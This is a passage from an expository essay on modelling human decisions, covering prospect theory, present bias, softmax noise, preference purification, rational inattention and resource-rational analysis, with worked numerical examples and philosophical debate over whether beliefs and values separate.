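But Tversky and Kahneman's own value function does not produce such an *r*. With α at 0.88, $2,500,000 is worth 4.1 times as much as $500,000, and the theory predicts that people will take the mixture. Their estimates came from gambles over a few hundred dollars, and the value function has to flatten out much more to fit choices about fortunes. The formula can explain the Allais pattern, but parameters estimated for one range of money don't fit another.

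### Now and later

A similar amendment deals with time. Many people offered $10 today or $12 tomorrow take the $10, but the same people often wait for the $12 when the choice is between $10 in a year and $12 in a year and a day. The standard model multiplies utility by a factor δ for each day of delay. If we treat these sums as utilities, a person who takes $10 today must have a δ below 0.833. That person should also choose the $10 in the delayed offer, because the additional 365 days reduce the value of both amounts by the same factor.

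Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, studied savers whose discounting makes them depart from their own earlier plans. The usual formula for this present bias adds one number, β:

*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

The formula multiplies the value of everything after today by an extra factor, β. If β is 0.7 and δ is practically 1, $12 tomorrow is worth $8.40 now, so the person takes $10 today instead. When the same choice is a year away, the $10 and $12 are worth $7 and $8.40, so the person plans to wait for the $12, but they will change their mind once the year has passed.

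People who foresee this have a reason to limit their own later choices. The consumer in Laibson's model can put money into an asset that takes a period to sell, so that they can't spend it on impulse. The model predicts that spending follows income closely, and explains why people are more willing to spend from some assets than from others.

Other people do not foresee it. Suppose a chore takes 10 units of effort today and a fifth more with each day of delay. If β, the weight a person gives to future effort, is 0.7, doing the chore tomorrow feels like 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 units, so the person puts it off. If they wrongly expect their β to be 0.9 tomorrow, they also expect to do it then, because 12 is less than 0.9 × 14.4. But tomorrow β is still 0.7, so waiting another day feels like 10.1 units, less than the 12 needed to do the chore at once, and they put it off again. Modelling this behaviour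 requires two changes to the rational agent, one to its values and one to its beliefs about itself.

Besides showing present bias, people can misjudge what they will want later because their present tastes influence the prediction. Economists call this projection bias and model the predicted tastes as a blend of present and future ones. In a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to someone who is hungry and 4 to someone who has just eaten, and an apple is always worth 6. A hungry worker choosing for after lunch, who gives present and future tastes equal weight, values the bar at 7 and orders it. A worker who has just eaten, choosing for the same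 time, values it at 4 and orders the apple.

### Random errors

The usual formula for noisy rationality, called softmax, can include a noise level *T*, which controls how far choices depend on expected utility:

P(act) = exp(EU(act) / *T*) / sum of exp(EU / *T*) over all the acts

As *T* approaches zero, the agent always picks the best act, and as it grows, the agent comes closer to choosing at random. For the walker with the umbrella, two noise levels give these chances of carrying it:

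| Chance of rain | Carry or leave | *T* = 0.2 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.4 or 7.0 | 88% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 6.2 or 1.0 | over 99% | 93% |

The worse a mistake would be for the agent, the less often the agent makes it. This is realistic, which is why researchers use the formula so widely, whether they attribute the noise to carelessness or to limited mental precision.

With two options, though, softmax never makes the worse one more likely. The chance of choosing the better option is 1 / (1 + exp(−*D* / *T*)), where *D* is its lead in expected utility, and this is above one half whenever *D* is positive. On mornings with a 0.3 chance of rain, noise alone can make the walker leave the umbrella behind at most half the time. The walker who halves every forecast believes the chance of rain is 0.15, so carrying scores 7.7 and leaving scores 8.5. At a noise level of 0.2, this walker leaves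 the umbrella at home on 98% of such mornings. Changing *T* alone can't produce that rate, so the modeller has to add the bias separately.

The Allais choices show the same limit. The certainty has a higher expected utility than the mixture by 0.11 − 0.1*r*, and the 11% gamble leads the 10% gamble by the same amount. A noisy expected-utility maximiser would therefore choose the certainty as often as the 11% gamble. This also holds for a crowd whose members have different utilities and noise levels, provided that each person is equally noisy in both choices. If most people take the certainty and most refuse the 11% gamble, ordinary softmax noise does not explain the pattern.

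Noise can look like bias when the ideal choice is at the end of a range. Someone whose ideal number of cigarettes is zero can only err upwards, so noise alone would make them smoke too much on average. But zero would still be their most common choice, so noise alone doesn't explain why someone who says they want no cigarettes smokes twenty a day.

### Rabin's portable extensions

A modeller who can add a parameter for every awkward result can explain anything, and critics say this has happened. In *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics*, the economist Matthew Rabin (2013) proposes "portable extensions of existing models", which are meant to prevent it. A new model should contain the old one as a special case, at a particular value of a parameter, with the new psychology at other values. It should also apply wherever the old model makes predictions. The present-bias model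 meets both requirements, because setting its parameter β to 1 gives ordinary discounting, and the formula covers any choice that involves delay.

Rabin's slides for the Russell Sage Summer Institute (2016), a training camp for behavioural economists, include his guesses at better values for several parameters.

| Parameter | Standard model | Rabin's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias, β | 1 | 0.7 |
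| The β people expect to have later | 1 | 0.9 |
| Projection bias, as the weight on present tastes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight on gains and losses as such | 0 | 1 |
| Loss aversion, λ | no effect | 3 |

(In this version, people care about what they end up with as well as about gains and losses, so a λ of 3 makes a loss count twice as much as an equal gain.)

The advantage of this approach is that economists can test the new parameter in settings far from the experiment that suggested it. If β is 0.7 in people's borrowing, it should also help to predict how they put off diets and dissertations. Rabin argues that explaining some behaviour without present bias does not show that β is 1, unless 0.7 predicts that behaviour less well. He also complains that his colleagues look only at the cases the standard model gets wrong. In his view, a theory that explains one of those cases but would give wrong answers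 in 79 that the standard model gets right is a bad general theory.

This standard for the corrections seems right, though demanding. Prospect theory's weighting formula meets it better than its value function, which needs a different curve for large sums. Rabin admits that almost no model fully meets the standard, and in *Incorporating Limited Rationality into Economics* (2013) he describes the improvements he hopes for as imperfect and incremental.

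He also treats biases as a subject in their own right, rather than as side effects of hard problems, since he thinks many errors happen because the wrong answer is tempting, not because the right one is difficult. For example, the chance that a fair coin lands heads is always one half, which takes no effort to work out, yet people look for a pattern in recent flips.

Rabin argues for separating values from beliefs because people have values whether or not they act on them. Suppose someone trades shares constantly and retires $200,000 poorer as a result. Rabin would say that this person wanted more money but had mistaken beliefs about trading, whereas an economist who inferred values directly from behaviour might conclude that they wanted less. Rabin also warns against calling every surprising choice a mistake, since people may have preferences that economists did not expect.

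### Looking for the true preferences

If behaviour is the product of good preferences and a list of errors, we should be able to subtract the errors. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this preference purification. The aim is to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning and use those choices as the measure of what is good for them. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, want governments and employers to "nudge" people towards the decisions they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

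Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker turned the idea into a procedure. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave slightly inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers to estimate a value function, a probability weighting function and a loss-aversion parameter, λ. The doctor then replaces the weights with the true probabilities, sets λ to 1, keeps the value function, and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

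Suppose the *r* fitted to the Allais choices is 1.3, which is within the range prospect theory allows. Without the weights, the mixture is worth 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.89 = 1.02, slightly more than the certainty, and the 10% gamble still beats the 11% gamble. By this procedure, taking the certainty was the mistake. Savage first made the same two choices, but he kept the certainty and decided that taking the 10% gamble was his mistake.

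Infante and colleagues question whether people made a mistake. They would have if they had tried to calculate expected utility and used the wrong probabilities. But the experimenter has just told them the probabilities, and anyone asked for the chance of winning nothing in the mixture would say 1%. People only choose *as if* they had false beliefs. Infante and colleagues argue that expected utility is a fair first approximation to what people choose but not to how they reason, so a departure from it need not be a reasoning error. An economist can accept all of this and still use prospect theory to predict choices.

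An experiment with coffee mugs by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler shows the problem more plainly. Some students said whether they would rather have a mug or money, for each of a range of amounts. Others received a mug first and said whether they would sell it for each of the same amounts. Students were randomly assigned to the two groups, and all of them would leave with either a mug or some money. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling.

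Hardly anyone thinks that a mug becomes more than twice as valuable because an experimenter has just handed it over, so at least one of the two medians looks wrong. In prospect theory, sellers count the mug as a loss, and a λ of about 2.3 explains the gap. Setting λ to 1 then gives $3.12 as the true value. But the medians fit equally well if we suppose that the sellers are right and that people value things they don't yet have at only 44% of their worth, which makes the true value $7.12. The answer therefore depends on which parameter we call a distortion, and we make that choice before looking at the data.

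Money pumps don't help here either. A dealer would have to buy mugs from these students at $7.12 and sell them back at $3.12, losing $4 each time. Infante and colleagues make a similar point about a person who never trades anything they own. No single ranking of goods fits this person's behaviour, yet nobody can pump money out of them.

According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. Psychologists have explanations for the supposed distortions, such as people's attraction to whatever is in view, but economists simply assume that the inner agent is rational. There is no obvious reason to expect slow, reflective thinking, which some might identify with the inner agent, to have a complete set of preferences of its own. It evolved later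 than quick intuition, on top of that older system.

Their main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria puts at the front of the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but also perfect attention, memory, intelligence and self-control. He knows everything about the pleasure of cake and the benefits of fruit. If those facts and his own values don't settle which is better, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination, so he too may take whatever is at the front. If someone insists that he must have a fixed preference, he can make one up, but we would learn nothing from it about what Joe wants.

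Infante and colleagues allow that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as a household paying more for exactly the same electricity because it misread the tariffs. The tariffs can be ranked by price without relying on anyone's judgement, but cake and fruit have no such ranking. They would also let the doctor use the procedure to tidy up data. An economist whose model needs one home address per worker has to pick one for people with two homes, and nobody thinks the pick reveals where they really live.

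### Can the errors come out without an inner agent?

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, disputes the charge that purified preferences have no psychological basis. In his version of the story, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These facts about Joe are evidence that health matters more to him than sweets, and they don't require imagining a second agent inside him. Hausman also suggests offering people the same two options in a setting that favours neither.

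In their answer, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe Joe more fully. He cares about health and appearance, but also about small pleasures, and he thinks it is right to be resolute at some times and spontaneous at others. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, thinking about his waistline. He would have regretted being too short of money to buy it when he was hungry in the cafeteria. Both are Joe's judgements about what matters, and taking the one at the mirror as true assumes what Hausman set out to show. Asking Joe which setting reveals his real self may not help, because his answer could depend on where he is when asked.

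They also doubt that neutral settings exist. Experimenters can ask people to choose between two options, or to put a price on each. Neither method is obviously biased, but for some pairs of options people reliably choose one and put a higher price on the other.

Hausman's example still has some force. Someone who regrets every binge, plans to avoid the next one and pays for help has given much more evidence than someone who once walked past a mirror. But this evidence is about one person and one habit, so it does not support a general method for removing biases from everyone's choices.

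A later defence drops the inner agent and relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, however they came about. On this account, Joe's purified preferences are those of a coherent Joe who differs as little as possible from the real one. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to have cake, his attitudes conflict. Replacing the intention to have cake removes the conflict, and the defence doesn't have to assume that he had a hidden preference for fruit.

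But Joe could also become coherent by giving up his intention to stay healthy, which is just as small a change. Defenders can choose between the two changes by appealing to common knowledge about welfare, for example that health is usually good for people. This gives a sensible answer for Joe, but it brings in a value from outside his own attitudes.

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) thinks such ties are common, and one of her examples is a choice of flats. She agrees that purified preferences are best understood as the ones a person should have, and she grants for the sake of argument that rational people obey expected utility theory.

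| | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | small | medium | close |
| Flat D | medium | short | far |
| Flat E | large | long | medium distance |

A person who prefers whichever flat wins on more counts will prefer D to C, E to D and C to E. Rationality requires them to give up at least one of these preferences, but not any particular one, and they may never have decided how many minutes of commuting an extra room is worth. Someone who makes the Allais choices can likewise become consistent either by switching to the 11% gamble, as Savage did, or by switching to the mixture, which is bolder. Thoma suspects that often no fact about the person settles which change better fits their attitude to risk. The fallacy is to conclude that, because people ought to have precise preferences, an economist can measure the precise preferences they ought to have.

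Thoma therefore thinks that an economist who breaks the tie in favour of health, or of neutrality towards risk, is no longer measuring only what people themselves want. She does not object to this in principle, but thinks it should be done openly and under democratic control. The economist Stefano DellaVigna, who favours fitting behavioural models to data, also warns that it is easy to draw stronger conclusions about welfare than the models support.

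In *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022) present the difficulty as an impossibility result. They compare the ways economists infer the preferences that should count from the preferences people show. The methods differ mainly in whether they rely on consumer sovereignty, roughly the principle that people's own choices decide what is good for them, or on the assumption that the preferences that count are the same in every context. Purification needs this assumption, but behaviour that changes with context gives little reason to accept it. They conclude that there might be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent choices. Such inference could still work in special cases, such as the electricity bill.

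One remaining option is to accept an incomplete answer. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel count one thing as better for a person only if they prefer it in every context, excluding those where something clearly impaired their judgement. For a student who would value the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, $8 is better than the mug and the mug is better than $2. Their method doesn't rank the mug against amounts between $3.12 and $7.12.

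## Deriving the biases from limits on attention and computation

The limited-resources view tries to derive corrections such as loss aversion, probability weighting and softmax noise from a single source, the scarcity of attention, memory and time to think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe this approach as understanding human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. The agent maximises:

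expected utility of its choices − cost of the attention and thinking behind them

A good compromise between the two terms can look like a bias to anyone who ignores the second. Three mechanisms show how this works.

### Paying to find out

Suppose the walker with the umbrella has a credence of 0.3 in rain and can learn more by studying the sky or phoning a friend further west. Rational inattention, an approach introduced by the economist Christopher Sims, treats this as a purchase. The agent chooses what to find out and how thoroughly, and pays for every reduction in uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone who thinks all the possibilities equally likely. The cost of an inquiry is:

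λ × (entropy before − expected entropy afterwards)

Here λ is a price, the utility the agent gives up for each unit of information. (In prospect theory, the same letter stands for loss aversion.) Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, point out that this cost is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the agent has to ask, so it makes sense if every question costs the same. They proved that an agent who inquires in the best possible way will choose option *i* with probability:

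P(*i*) = *w*ᵢ exp(*v*ᵢ / λ) / sum of *w*ⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ / λ) over all the options

In this formula *v*ᵢ is what option *i* is really worth in the circumstances, and *w*ᵢ is how often the agent picks it on average across all circumstances. If the options look alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the formula is ordinary softmax, with λ in place of the noise level. Here the randomness comes from the agent's decision not to find out everything, whereas economists usually fit the noise level to data without explaining it.

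For the walker, carrying the umbrella is better by 6 points if it rains, and leaving it is better by 2 points if it stays dry. The best strategy gives these frequencies:

| Price of information, λ | Carries it when it rains | Carries it when it is dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | over 99% | 7% |
| 2 | 94% | 22% |
| 4 | 85% | 44% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% |

At a price of 16 the walker doesn't inquire and always carries the umbrella, which is the better choice at a credence of 0.3. At a price of 2 the walker makes both kinds of mistake, but carries an unneeded umbrella more often than they get caught in the rain without one, which is the worse mistake. An observer who knew the weather would see a bias towards umbrellas, which the model produces without a separate parameter for it.

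When information carries this penalty, the best policy is to inquire a little. With the penalty subtracted, the walker expects 7.89 points, compared with 7.58 for finding out for certain and 7.40 for not inquiring.

The formula also avoids a known fault of softmax. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, softmax gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the traveller takes the train less often even though the colour of a bus doesn't matter to them. Matějka and McKay show that a rationally inattentive traveller treats the two buses as one option and still takes the train half the time.

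When attention is limited, adding an option can also make an existing one more popular. Someone may always take a safe option because it isn't worth checking whether a riskier one is better today. If they are also offered a bet that wins or loses a large sum depending on the same facts, checking becomes worthwhile, and they will sometimes discover that the risky option they used to ignore is the best of the three. No model that gives each option a value plus a random error can produce this.

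### Misjudging amounts of money

People often turn down small gambles that are slightly better than fair. A curved utility function explains this poorly, because one curved enough to matter for a few dollars would make people refuse extremely good bets for larger sums. Prospect theory explains the refusals by loss aversion. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2020) explains them by noise in how the mind represents numbers.

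Their starting point is how people compare clouds of dots without counting. Accuracy depends on the ratio of the two numbers, so telling 10 dots from 12 is about as hard as telling 50 from 60. Khaw and colleagues suggest that people use the same rough sense of quantity when they judge a gamble quickly, even if they could repeat the exact sums of money on request. In their model this happens in three steps:

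1. The mind represents each amount as its logarithm plus random noise with standard deviation ν.
2. It estimates the amount from this noisy signal and from experience of what amounts are usual. If the logarithms of the usual amounts have standard deviation σ, the best estimate is proportional, on average, to the amount raised to the power β, where β = σ² / (σ² + ν²).
3. The person takes whichever option has the higher estimated average payoff.

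The second step pulls estimates towards the usual amount, which is sensible when the signal is unreliable, but it also makes large and small amounts seem closer together than they are. If β is 0.9, a prize twice as large as another typically seems only 1.87 times as large. A 50% chance of $20 then looks worse than a sure $10, even to someone who only wants to make as much money as possible on average.

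With σ at 0.3, a person choosing between a sure $10 and a 50% chance of a prize would behave as follows:

| Noise, ν | β | Prize accepted half the time | Accepts a $20 prize | Accepts a $25 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.9 | $21.60 | 29% | 85% |
| 0.15 | 0.8 | $23.80 | 21% | 59% |

More noise makes the person more cautious and less consistent. The model also predicts that only the ratio of the two amounts matters, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change the percentages.

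To test this, Khaw and colleagues gave 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices each between a sure amount and a 58% chance of a larger one. The sure amount ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was up to four times as large. The experimenters avoided round numbers, which might have encouraged exact arithmetic, and repeated each choice several times in random order to see how consistent the students were.

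How often the students gambled depended mainly on the ratio, as predicted. For 19 of the 20, this simple model did better overall than one with a separate curve for each sure amount, after accounting for the extra parameters. It also fitted better than two models with the same number of free parameters that combined a curved utility function with random error. Students whose choices were less sensitive to the size of the prize were generally more risk-averse, a connection that the rival models do not imply.

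Other experiments also provide evidence. In a replication by Garcia and colleagues, people who compared numbers of dots less precisely also made more erratic and more cautious choices about money. Several experimenters have made people more cautious by having them remember a list of letters or numbers while choosing, though one team found that this mainly made choices more random.

The same mechanism explains why people who avoid risky gains often accept risky losses. A $20 loss also seems less than twice as large as a $10 loss, so a 50% chance of losing $20 looks better than losing $10 for certain. If people also represent probabilities noisily, the model produces a probability weighting curve like the one in prospect theory. But this requires more parameters, and loss aversion appears only if people expect gains and losses to differ in typical size. Khaw and colleagues leave open whether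 that is realistic.

The amounts in the experiment were also small. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), the same three economists asked people how much they would pay for lotteries and found that the size of the stakes did affect attitudes to risk. They attribute this to cognitive noise as well, but the rule that only ratios matter evidently does not hold for every way of asking people about risky choices.

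### Which outcomes come to mind

Most real decisions have too many possible outcomes to consider, so a person may imagine only a few. The obvious method is to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability and average their utilities. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu use Russian roulette to show how badly this can fail in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. In their example, the player has a 5/6 chance of surviving, and the thrill of survival has a utility of 1, while death has a utility of minus one billion. Someone who imagines three outcomes has a 58% chance of never thinking of death, and would then play. To refuse at least 99.99% of the time, they would have to imagine 51 outcomes. If a disaster had a one-in-a-million chance, someone who imagined 700,000 outcomes would still miss it about half the time.

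A better method is to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how extreme they are, and then give the extreme ones less weight in the average to compensate. In Russian roulette, death then comes to mind first almost every time, so one imagined outcome is enough to decide. The resulting utility estimates are biased, but they vary so much less that the decisions are better.

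When there are two options, the method reduces to counting. Suppose a ticket has a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1, and the alternative is a sure $1. The ticket is worth $9 on average. A person imagines two outcomes, picks the option that does better in more of them, and tosses a coin to break ties. If they imagine each outcome with its actual probability, they choose the ticket 10% of the time. If they favour outcomes that make a large difference between the options, they choose it 84% of the time.

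Such a person would remember extreme events too easily and overestimate how common they are. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and to rate how extreme each was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. Across 37 events, people tended to overestimate the more extreme ones by more, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated suicide by 927% and divorce by 27%, and underestimated moving home by 52%.

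This result is weaker than it looks, because the extreme events were often rare. Noisy coding alone would make people overestimate small numbers, whether or not the event was extreme. Better evidence comes from experiments by Madan, Ludvig and Spetch, who found that people remember extreme outcomes more often than equally frequent moderate ones.

### Stakes and credences

Rational inattention models keep values and beliefs separate in the objective function. The agent starts with credences, a utility function and a penalty for acquiring information, and a theorist can choose each independently. But the credences the agent ends up with depend on what is at stake.

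At a price of 2, the walker finishes the inquiry with a credence in rain of either 0.64 or 0.03, and carries the umbrella only in the first case. Now suppose the walker is going to an interview, so that being soaked is worth −10 instead of 0. The weather, the starting credence and the price of information stay the same. The best inquiry now ends with a credence of either 0.63 or 0.0002, because the walker wants to be nearly certain of a dry day before leaving the umbrella behind, and so looks harder for signs of rain. The change in values has changed the walker's beliefs, so the two are not causally independent.

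But the change does not favour what the walker hopes or fears. In both cases, the walker's possible final credences, weighted by how often the walker reaches them, average 0.3. If dread raised the walker's credence to 0.6 whatever the sky looked like, that would be closer to motivated reasoning. Rational inattention gives a reason to expect people to know more about what matters to them, but not to believe what suits them.

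Sampling ties beliefs and values together more closely. In the model of Lieder and colleagues, each experience leaves a memory whose strength depends on how extreme it was. A gambler may have lost $1 on 1,345 occasions and won $1,000 once, and the single win may come to mind about as readily as all the losses together. Ease of recall reflects both how often something happened and how much it mattered. Because memory doesn't store the two separately, people overestimate how often extreme events happen. But the theorist still needs separate probabilities and utilities to explain why this kind of memory is useful.

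The most direct evidence that goals affect how people represent a task comes from Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. In their model, a planner chooses which parts of a task to keep in mind, and the value of a simplified picture is:

utility of the plan it leads to, when carried out in the real task − number of parts in the picture

Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, and an agent loses one point for each step it takes and one for each obstacle it keeps in mind while planning. If keeping two obstacles in mind is enough to find the best route, which takes 12 steps, the agent scores −14. Keeping all seven in mind leads to the same route but scores −19. Ignoring one of the two that matter produces a plan that runs into a wall.

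Ho and colleagues had 161 people guide a dot through 12 such mazes, with the whole maze in view, and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model's planner would have included in its representation of the maze. In a second set of mazes, some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. Another group tried to recall which obstacles had been present, and the model predicted their accuracy and confidence.

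To check whether people might simply remember whatever was striking or near their path, the researchers showed some people the same patterns during an unrelated task, and had others follow a trail of markers along a route that an earlier participant had planned. The model still helped explain the planners' memories after allowing for the results of both groups. It also predicted which obstacles people chose to uncover when they had to reveal them one at a time with a mouse.

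This is good evidence that what people want affects which facts they use, but not that they get the facts wrong to suit themselves. The planners left obstacles out but had no reason to wish them elsewhere. The model also keeps the utility function fixed while the picture of the maze changes, so it is still a factored model with an extra step.

### Choosing the cost

Critics can object that a theorist who is free to choose the cost of information can explain anything. If people ignore something useful, the theorist can assume that the cost of learning it was too high. Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results "depend crucially on the cost function we use". Many models of choice give each option a fixed value plus a random error. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that for any such model, and any one set of starting credences, some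 information cost leads a rationally inattentive agent to choose with the same frequencies. A good fit to one set of choices is therefore weak evidence that people weigh the benefit of information against its cost in the way the theorist supposes.

The result applies to one set of starting credences at a time, so a theorist can still estimate the cost in one situation, keep it fixed, and predict what people will do when their credences or options change. Different costs lead to different predictions. For example, under the entropy cost an agent never becomes completely certain of anything that matters to the choice, but under a related cost described in *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021), the agent sometimes does. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, adds a single parameter for the difficulty of telling options apart, and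 shows that the arrival of a new product provides more than enough information to test it.

It is better still to measure the limit in a different task. Garcia and colleagues measured noise in a task that used dots and no money, and it predicted people's caution about money, so the noise was not a free parameter. Few of the other cost functions have passed such a test. Adding a parameter to the cost function whenever the model fails to fit the data would repeat the habit this approach was meant to replace.

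The effort a mental process takes may vary even within one person. Haas and Klein (2020) argue in *Holistic resource-rational analysis* that mental processes compete for shared resources, so a theorist who studies one process at a time will miss an important constraint on it. Some errors, such as looking for patterns in coin flips (Rabin's example), don't seem to save any effort.

Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects to treating a method's assumption as a conclusion about people. To generate hypotheses, a researcher can assume that people use their resources optimally without claiming that they really do. Lieder and Griffiths reply that the method is useful even if people are only roughly resource-rational. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it weakens the support for the claim that the biases are not mistakes.

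### Deciding how to decide

Working out the best way to save effort takes effort. Finding the best inquiry into the weather is a harder problem for the walker than deciding whether to carry an umbrella. At a price of 2, the best inquiry is worth only 0.31 points more than finding out for certain. If designing it takes more than 0.31 points' worth of effort, the walker should not design it. But deciding whether to design it also takes effort, as does deciding whether to make that decision, and so on without end.

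The same difficulty appears in the other models. The ideal way to imagine outcomes depends on how far each one is from the option's expected utility, which is the number the person is trying to estimate. A person seems to need a plan before they can know which obstacles in a maze are safe to ignore. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good simplifications, and ask only whether people's planning is consistent with having found them. Khaw and colleagues likewise assume that people use the best rule for judging gambles, without explaining how they learn it.

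One reply is that nobody solves these problems afresh each time. Lieder and colleagues replace the unknown expected utility with the average outcome of earlier decisions in similar situations, which the brain appears to track automatically. The effort of learning a habit of attention this way is spread over thousands of decisions, and the regress stops because no one has to calculate anything in advance. However, the habit will be only roughly optimal, and only where circumstances resemble those in which the person learned it.

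Frydman and Jin found some evidence of such learning. People's choices between gambles became more sensitive to the amounts when the experiment used a narrower range, as if their sense of quantity had adjusted to the sums on offer. Learning is a less convincing answer for decisions people make once or twice in their lives, such as whether to emigrate, because they have had little chance to discover what is worth thinking about.

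## Treating values, beliefs and decisions as entangled

On the limited-resources view, an agent still starts with credences and a separate utility function, even if it then takes shortcuts in using them. People who think the parts are entangled reject that starting point to different degrees. Some think people can separate their values from their beliefs, but only with effort. Others doubt that the division suits any intelligent agent, or think a person is more like a committee.

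### Separate parts take work

*Human decision processes are not well factored*, an essay from Conjecture, starts from the observation that when evidence threatens people's political values, they often react first by denying it or looking harder for its flaws. A defender of the factored model would call this an error in how people form beliefs from evidence. The essay questions the model because it has to assume so many such errors, and treats the reaction as normal for a mind whose values, beliefs and decision theory "do not exist independently".

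Its main example is a conversation at work. Someone has an idea for a tool, and a colleague asks what it is for, whether there is a better way to do the job, and whether building it is the best use of anyone's time. These are reasonable questions with factual answers, but the inventor's factual claims about the tool are mixed with liking the idea, partly because it is their own. To use the colleague's points, the inventor first has to work out which parts of the idea are claims about the world, and accept that this may feel bad.

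On this view, a person builds a clean belief for a particular occasion. This takes time and effort, so it is not always worthwhile. The result also applies only to that occasion, so the inventor may reach a sober view of this tool and be just as defensive about the next one.

The example has two readings. Suppose a manager asks the inventor, before the conversation, how likely the tool is to save the team time. Perhaps the inventor's credence is 0.8, and would be 0.5 if someone else had thought of the tool. Then a value has influenced a belief, so the two are not causally independent, but the factored model can still describe both. Or perhaps the inventor has no such credence, only a general enthusiasm that leads them to say 0.9 in a sales pitch and 0.6 when betting money. The essay's wording fits this more radical reading, but its example fits either. Answers that vary with the question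 could also be noise.

A reader commenting on *Human decision processes are not well factored* suggested that the political case is really about trust. People learn most of what they know about distant or abstract matters from others, and it is dangerous to accept beliefs from someone they are in conflict with. A perfectly factored agent would be wary too. Suppose its credence in a claim is 0.5, and an opponent would make the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Hearing the claim from the opponent raises the agent's credence only to 0.57. Hearing it from a friend who would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false raises the credence to 0.9. This could account for much political stubbornness, but it doesn't explain the inventor's reaction, because the colleague is on the same side.

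Another commenter went further than Conjecture and argued that no agent with bounded rationality can keep the parts separate. To update its beliefs on evidence alone, an agent would have to consider every possible model of the world and adjust each one. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations, and each additional fact doubles that number. Real agents must therefore rely on heuristics, which the commenter thinks cannot be independent of the rest of the mind.

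That last step needs more support. A chess program can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games, yet its programmers can write the rules for scoring positions separately from the search. A shortcut can also be inaccurate without being biased towards what the agent hopes is true. The argument needs a reason why shortcuts would draw on values. The maze experiments of Ho and colleagues provide a reason why values would affect which facts people consider, but not what they believe about those facts.

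### Signals that describe and direct

Some mental states may never have had a separate belief part and value part. In Anscombe's example, a shopper's list directs what he buys, while a detective following him keeps a list that records it. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, proposes that some representations direct and record at once, and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

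Millikan's simplest example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call serves its function only if there is food where the hen is, so it describes where food is. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it also directs them to come and eat. Millikan assumes that a chick runs when it hears the call, without first forming the belief that there is food over there, retrieving a desire to eat, and inferring that it should go.

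Millikan insists that such a call is more primitive than a belief or a desire, so it is not just the two joined together. Beliefs and desires are useful to an animal only in combination, so an animal that has them separately must also be able to reason from the pair to an action. The benefit is that it can use the same belief for different purposes. Millikan's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet helps her stay dry and also work out whether Susan has returned it. A chick can't use the call this way. If a hawk were watching the feeding place, a chick that believed "there is food over there" could use the belief to predict where the hawk would strike, and keep away. A chick that can only respond to the call would run towards the hawk.

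Bees are a harder case, because there is some evidence that a bee has a map of its surroundings in its head, and that another bee's dance causes it to mark the nectar on this map. Millikan argues that the mark is still a pushmi-pullyu representation, even though it looks like a pure belief, if the bee only ever uses it to fly there and collect nectar. The test is the range of uses, so separate storage alone would not make something a belief.

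Evolution often turns a structure with several uses into more specialised ones, so Millikan expects beliefs and desires to have come later. She also expects the older kind to survive wherever it works just as well, and her main candidate is human intentions. When someone intends to be in Leeds on Friday, the same state of mind gets them to buy a ticket and lets them know to decline a dinner in London that day. A second record of where they will be on Friday would waste space. Social rules may work the same way. A parent who says "we don't eat peas with our fingers" is telling a child both what people do and what to do.

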